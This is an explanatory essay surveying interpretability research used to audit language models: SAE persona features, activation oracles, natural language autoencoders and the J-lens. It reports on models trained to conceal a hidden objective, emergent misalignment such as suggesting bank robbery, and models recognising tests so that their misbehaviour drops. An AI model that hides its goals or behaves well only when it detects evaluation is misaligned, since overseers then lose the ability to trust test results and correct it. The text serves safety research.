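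The replica also hid its objective better than the original. When Marks and colleagues asked their model to complete a sentence about why "the assistant" behaved strangely, 11.4% of the completions revealed something about reward-model bias. After it was trained not to confess, the replica revealed almost nothing. An auditing method's success therefore depends heavily on how the target learned to hide, and one model is weak evidence for general conclusions. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) provides a broader test with 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours.

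### When bad advice makes a model malicious

Betley and colleagues found that fine-tuning GPT-4o to write insecure code also made it give malicious answers to unrelated questions, an unintended effect they called *emergent misalignment*. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) produced the same effect by training models on bad advice about health, law, car maintenance and other subjects. When asked for ways to make money quickly, a model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank.

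The OpenAI researchers looked for the cause by comparing the model before and after fine-tuning:

1. Run both versions on 44 questions that might bring out bad behaviour, and pass their activations through an SAE with 2.1 million features.
2. Pick about 1,000 features whose average activity rose after fine-tuning.
3. Add each feature's direction to the original model to see whether it becomes malicious, and subtract it from the fine-tuned models to see whether they improve.
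4. Read the texts that activate the features with the strongest effects.

Ten features stood out. The strongest, named "toxic persona", responds to quotations from morally dubious characters and to jailbreaks that have a chatbot play a role. Several others respond to sarcasm, including satirical bad advice.

These features suggest that fine-tuning amplifies some of the many characters a model learned to imitate during pretraining, such as a villain or a sarcastic adviser. These characters are more likely to give the bad car advice that the fine-tuning rewards, but they also behave badly on other subjects. Some reasoning models that the researchers had rewarded for bad answers mentioned a "bad boy persona" in their written reasoning.

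Subtracting the toxic-persona direction reduced misalignment in the fine-tuned models. The researchers kept each intervention weak enough that no more than 10% of answers became incoherent, so the improvement can come with some loss of quality. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) reports similar results in four open models. Steering single features returned misaligned models to nearly their original rates of misalignment, and could make aligned models misbehave up to 62% of the time.

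Ordinary training, though, repaired the insecure-code model so well that other methods had little room to improve on it. Training on about 120 examples of secure code cut the model's misalignment score to 0.1%, and training on correct health advice cut it to 0.5%. The health advice seems to have reduced the broader misbehaviour more than the insecure coding itself, since the model trained on it remained more likely to write insecure code than the one retrained on secure code.

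The feature was more useful as a warning, because its activity had already risen when 5% of the fine-tuning examples were bad and the misalignment score was still zero. Bad behaviour appeared in the evaluation only when 25% of the health advice or 75% of the code was bad. The feature was also more active in a model trained to cheat on coding tasks, which scored zero on the same evaluation but had become more deceptive in other ways.

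"Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment" reports that the feature perfectly separated the misaligned models from the aligned ones. The researchers had ranked the features by how much their activation rose in nine of those misaligned models, so this is weaker evidence than it sounds. Wang and colleagues also admit that the audit was easy, because they already knew the misbehaviour, could reproduce it and had a grader for it, and the fine-tuning was short. The section on comparing the two models and the experiments with mixed data are worth reading closely.

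*Persona Vectors* (2025), a paper from Anthropic's fellowship program, finds vectors for character traits without using SAEs. Given a description of a trait such as flattery, the method generates prompts that encourage or discourage it, then takes the difference between the model's average activations in the two cases. Researchers can use the resulting vector to monitor the trait or to flag training data that would strengthen it. They can also add the vector during fine-tuning, which makes training less likely to push the weights in that direction. This is simpler than using an SAE, but researchers have to specify the trait in advance.

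### From the logit lens to activation oracles

Reading an activation as words would help an auditor who doesn't know what to look for. The oldest way to do this in GPT models is the *logit lens*, which the blogger nostalgebraist introduced in 2020. It multiplies the residual stream at an intermediate layer by the unembedding matrix, as if that layer were the last.

In the toy model from the start of this reading list, the stream begins as (1, 0, 1), becomes (1, 2, 1) after the attention head and ends as (1, 3, 4) after the MLP layer. The logit lens scores "Paris" and "London" equally at the first two stages, with 1 point each and then 3 each, but gives them 7 and 4 at the end. So the preference for "Paris" appears only after the MLP layer.

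At the last layer, the logit lens gives the model's real logits. At earlier layers, it assumes that information is stored along the same directions, and the words it produces are often nonsense. The *tuned lens* learns a correction for each layer by training it to predict the model's final output. This can hide intermediate steps, because the lens tends to skip ahead to the answer. Neither lens tests whether the model uses the word it shows, so researchers still have to change the activation and see how the model's output changes.

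In December 2025, Karvonen and colleagues presented *Activation oracles*, which are language models trained to answer questions about activations in sentences. Researchers insert an activation into the model in place of a word, then ask about it. In one training dataset, the activations come from a chatbot whose system prompt contains its instructions, so the trainers know what the activations should contain and can mark the answers. Researchers then test whether the oracle also answers new questions correctly, which they can do only where someone knows the right answer.

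Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained their own oracles and found that rewording a question could change the scores by 10 percentage points. The oracles' answers also included confident fabrications. One oracle, given a question about a reply on bypassing electronic locks, produced the false explanation that a code was meant to be a memorable brand name. The question itself may give an oracle enough information to produce a plausible answer, so asking "Does the model think the user is Russian?" is risky.

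### Explanations that have to rebuild the activation

A *natural language autoencoder*, or NLA, resembles an SAE with English in the middle. A *verbalizer* turns an activation *h* into a few paragraphs of text, and a *reconstructor* turns the text back into an activation. Both begin as copies of the model under study, and training rewards the pair for making

|*h* − reconstruction|²

as small as possible. Nobody asks a leading question, and nobody needs to know the right answer. The main score is the share of variance explained:

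1 − (average error) / (average error from always guessing the mean activation)

If guessing the mean gave an error of 0.5 and the NLA gave an error of 0.15, the score would be 0.7. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues reached scores between 0.6 and 0.8 on three Claude models.

This objective doesn't require the text to be true, or even readable, since the two halves could develop a private code. To discourage this, the researchers first trained both halves on ordinary summaries. They later checked for a code by paraphrasing the explanations, shuffling their bullet points or translating them into French. These changes made the reconstructions only slightly worse, so most of the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the words.

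Many details in the explanations are nevertheless false. For example, the NLA named a chronicle that a passage about Korean historical records didn't mention. Statements about the general theme were right more often than specific ones, and statements that recurred at several nearby tokens were more reliable than those that appeared once. But these checks cover only statements about the input text. Statements about a model's beliefs can't be checked the same way, because there is no record of those beliefs to compare them with.

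The researchers changed the NLA's explanations and tested the effect on the model. When Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the couplet about grabbing a carrot, the NLA's explanation included "rabbit" before the second line began. They replaced "rabbit" with "mouse" and "habit" with "house", rebuilt activations from the original and edited explanations, and added the difference to the model. The rhyme changed about half the time. In another test, a system prompt rewarded even numbers while the user asked for an odd one, and Claude usually gave an even number. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the explanation made odd answers more common. Because the edit didn't mention odd numbers, this is better evidence than the rhyme test, where adding "mouse" might simply make the model more likely to write that word.

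NLAs also gave researchers leads they could check by other means. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, and the NLA explanations described the user as a native Russian speaker long before the model switched languages. This suggested a problem in the training data, where researchers then found foreign prompts that had been translated into English but paired with replies in the original language.

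The most important use so far is detecting *evaluation awareness*, a model's recognition that it is being tested. If a model behaves well only during tests, the tests don't show how it will behave in real use. The researchers read NLA explanations at 50 random tokens in each transcript and counted the model as aware if any explanation described a test. This flagged 4% of ordinary coding sessions, two conversations that were both about designing evaluations. It flagged more than 5% of transcripts in 10 of 16 evaluations, and in seven of those ten the model never mentioned a test in its written output. The rate tended to fall when prompts were rewritten to look more realistic, as expected, but a rate of 20% doesn't mean the model is 20% sure it is being tested. On a test that tempts the model to commit blackmail, the NLA detected less awareness than the model had expressed in writing, probably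 because the answer was long and most of the sampled tokens fell outside the part that mentioned a test.

They also returned to the Haiku model with the hidden objective. AI agents with an NLA could trace the model's odd behaviour to reward-model bias without seeing any of its training data, whereas an SAE trained on the same generic text as the NLA didn't reliably help. The NLA began as a copy of the audited model, which had been trained on the fake Oxford study, but a real auditor could also start from such a copy. The result still calls for some caution, because an NLA trained on a later layer missed the concept, and the researchers had extended the grading rules to give more credit for evidence from a model's internals. When agents could search only the pretraining documents, they did well by searching for "reward model", and the NLA didn't improve on that.

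The case studies on switching languages and on rewards are good places to start, followed by the section on false statements.

### A workspace made of words

Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, go back to the logit lens and correct it. Their *Jacobian lens*, or J-lens, measures how a small change in the stream at one layer affects the final layer, at the same token and all later ones. The average over 1,000 prompts is a matrix, *J*, for each layer. The scores for an activation *h* are then

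softmax(*U* · norm(*J h*))

where *U* is the unembedding matrix and "norm" is the final layer normalisation. If *J* changes nothing, this is the logit lens. Suppose "web" has the unembedding column (1, 0), "spider" has (0, 1), and an early activation is (3, 1). The logit lens ranks "web" first. If later layers typically swap the two entries, then *J h* is (1, 3), and the J-lens ranks "spider" first.

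Averaging over prompts picks out what the activation would make the model output in general, not just in one sentence. Each word in the vocabulary has its own direction at each layer. Usually no more than about 25 of these directions are strongly active at once, and together they account for at most a tenth of the variance in the activations. The researchers call this part of the activation the *J-space*.

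To test whether the words affect the model's answer, the researchers swap the activation's components along the two words' directions. If the directions for "spider" and "ant" are (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), the swap changes an activation of (4, 1, 7) to (1, 4, 7), leaving everything outside those two directions the same. Claude Sonnet 4.5 completes "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" with "8". After the swap it answers "6", although neither animal appears in the prompt or the answer. Across 50 such prompts, the swap produced the expected new answer 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54% in Haiku 4.5.

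To test whether the "spider" direction simply contains some of "8", the researchers also swapped the answers directly. Swapping the animals took effect earlier in the network, by about 17% of its depth. They also found directions for the hidden concepts without using the J-lens and split each into a part inside the J-space and a remainder. Swapping the J-space part changed the answer in 61% of cases, even though it held only about 10–15% of the variance. Swapping the remainder changed the answer in 28% of cases, and in 6% when the researchers prevented that swap from altering the J-space.

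Another experiment shows what the J-space isn't needed for. The researchers gave the model a Spanish passage and exchanged "Spanish" for "French":

| Task | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Name the language | Spanish | French |
| Name a famous author in that language | García Márquez | Victor Hugo |
| Give the word for "hello" | Hola | Bonjour |
| Continue the passage | Fluent Spanish | Fluent Spanish |
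| Does the passage switch language? (a French sentence has been inserted) | Yes | Yes |

"Spanish" appeared in the J-lens during all of these tasks, but changing it had no effect on the last two. A word's presence in the read-out therefore doesn't prove that the model is using it for the task.

Gurnee and colleagues compare these results to the *global workspace theory* of the brain, in which many specialised processes work unconsciously and a few contents become available to all of them at once. People can report those contents, hold them in mind and reason with them. The J-space seems to have similar functions. One direction for "France" can affect answers about the country's capital, language and continent. But in a test of 16 kinds of question about countries, months, animals and numbers, the exchange succeeded in only 76 of 192 trials, or 101 at double strength. Results were best for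 countries and poor for numbers.

The comparison with the brain is much more open to dispute than the experiments. Gurnee and colleagues concede that a transformer has no clearly separate input processors, and that information spreads through it in one forward pass instead of circulating through recurrent loops. They also don't know whether anything in the model resembles the sudden "ignition" with which a thought is supposed to enter the brain's workspace. A simpler limitation is that the lens finds only concepts that match a single token, so it may pick up "reward" but miss "reward-model bias".

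Some of the results are also unsurprising, because the method selects directions that affect what the model says, and these should affect its reports more than other directions do. That doesn't explain why exchanging two animals changes the number of legs the model gives. The results support a shared set of representations that several computations can use, but someone could accept this without calling it a workspace, and certainly without calling it conscious. Hugging Face's *J-Space*, which reproduces a small example on an open model, concludes that the work demonstrates neither the presence nor the absence of subjective experience. The original paper takes no position on this.

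Anthropic's *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* offers a view from neuroscience. Its contributors include two developers of the global workspace theory of the brain, who wrote *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (Dehaene and Naccache, 2026). They exchanged several rounds of comments with Jack Lindsey of Anthropic during the research, and the research paper changed partly in response.

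The J-lens has practical uses. It surfaced "reward" and "bias" in a model trained to please biased reward models, and "secretly" and "trick" in a model disposed to write malicious code. During some safety tests it surfaced "fake" and "fictional", and ablating those representations could make the model misbehave in ways it otherwise had not. The researchers also trained a model to state ethical principles whenever someone interrupted it and asked it to reflect. Its behaviour improved even when nobody interrupted, and ablating the new ethical words from the J-space largely undid the improvement.

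Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) is a plain-language summary of the full paper. In the full paper, the methods section, the experiments on hidden reasoning and the Spanish example are most worth reading closely.

### What should the field work on?

All of this work yields only a partial understanding of the model. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, which Nanda's team at Google DeepMind published in December 2025, explains that the team had deliberately stopped aiming for complete reverse engineering and begun choosing problems by how much they might help advanced AI go well. In his introduction to an earlier interview with Nanda, Robert Wiblin said Nanda thought the most ambitious vision for interpretability was "probably dead".

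The post's main example comes from Anthropic's tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The rate of misaligned behaviour had dropped to zero, apparently because the model had become better at recognising tests. When researchers subtracted a steering vector for evaluation awareness, the rate rose to about 8%. They made the vector from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and SAE features did no better.

The team draws a procedure from cases like this. Researchers choose a long-term goal, such as stopping models from acting differently during tests. They then find a *proxy task*, a measurable task on today's models that would show progress towards the goal. They try the simplest methods first, including prompts, probes and reading the model's written reasoning, and develop new ones only if those fail. The team also allows exploration driven by curiosity, but aims to limit it to about two weeks before looking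 for a task that could prove the idea wrong.

The team says it learned this lesson from its own earlier work on SAEs. It spent much of 2024 improving the trade-off between reconstruction error and sparsity without knowing what lower error would make possible. It learned more from testing SAE probes on unfamiliar data. It also lists reasons to doubt that complete reverse engineering is feasible, including superposition, self-repair after ablations, and the long chains of reasoning and tool use in current models.

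Proxy tasks can also mislead. A lie detector could do well on a benchmark by catching only models that write "I should lie now", and miss a model that plans its lies more carefully. The evaluation-awareness example has a similar weakness, because bad behaviour that appears after steering might be a side effect of the steering. The post acknowledges this problem in general terms.

In work from Anthropic, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used NLAs while auditing Claude Opus 4.6 before its release. They plan to check for unspoken evaluation awareness in similar future audits.

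Some researchers think this gives up too much. In the discussion under *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* on the Alignment Forum, one commenter argued that Newton and Darwin couldn't have predicted the uses of their theories before they had them. Researchers who pursue only what should be useful within ten years may steer away from such discoveries. Others replied that most progress comes from small steps, which could reduce the risk considerably. One longtime critic thought the change of course was overdue and that the field's disappointments had been entirely foreseeable.

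*The pragmatic interpretability trap* objects to how the pragmatic programme measures success. Studying a model's internals takes extra work, but the results are judged against those of methods that skip it. Projects then continue if they do better on the metric, whether or not anyone understands the model better. The essay uses NLAs as an example, because nobody can trace which part of an activation led to a sentence, and the verbalizer may invent the thoughts it is supposed to reveal.

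The best argument for the ambitious programme, to my reader's likely surprise, comes from the audits themselves.

A proxy task needs a known answer, such as a planted objective or misbehaviour that a grader can recognise. A future model might have a problem that nobody thought to plant, and a tool that passed every existing test could still miss it. A complete account of the computation would at least show which parts remained unexplained. So work on weight-sparse models and parameter decomposition still matters, even though it can't yet help anyone audit Claude.

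The DeepMind team calls full reverse engineering one bet among several and says it can't rule out success with more time and investment. It doesn't claim that such work is useless or should stop. The two sides disagree more about how to judge the work in the meantime. The team would judge it by results on practical tasks, whereas its critics expect those results to come last. The post's case study of SAEs is the most useful part for someone choosing a project. Nanda's talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (2025) is a shorter introduction to the same argument.
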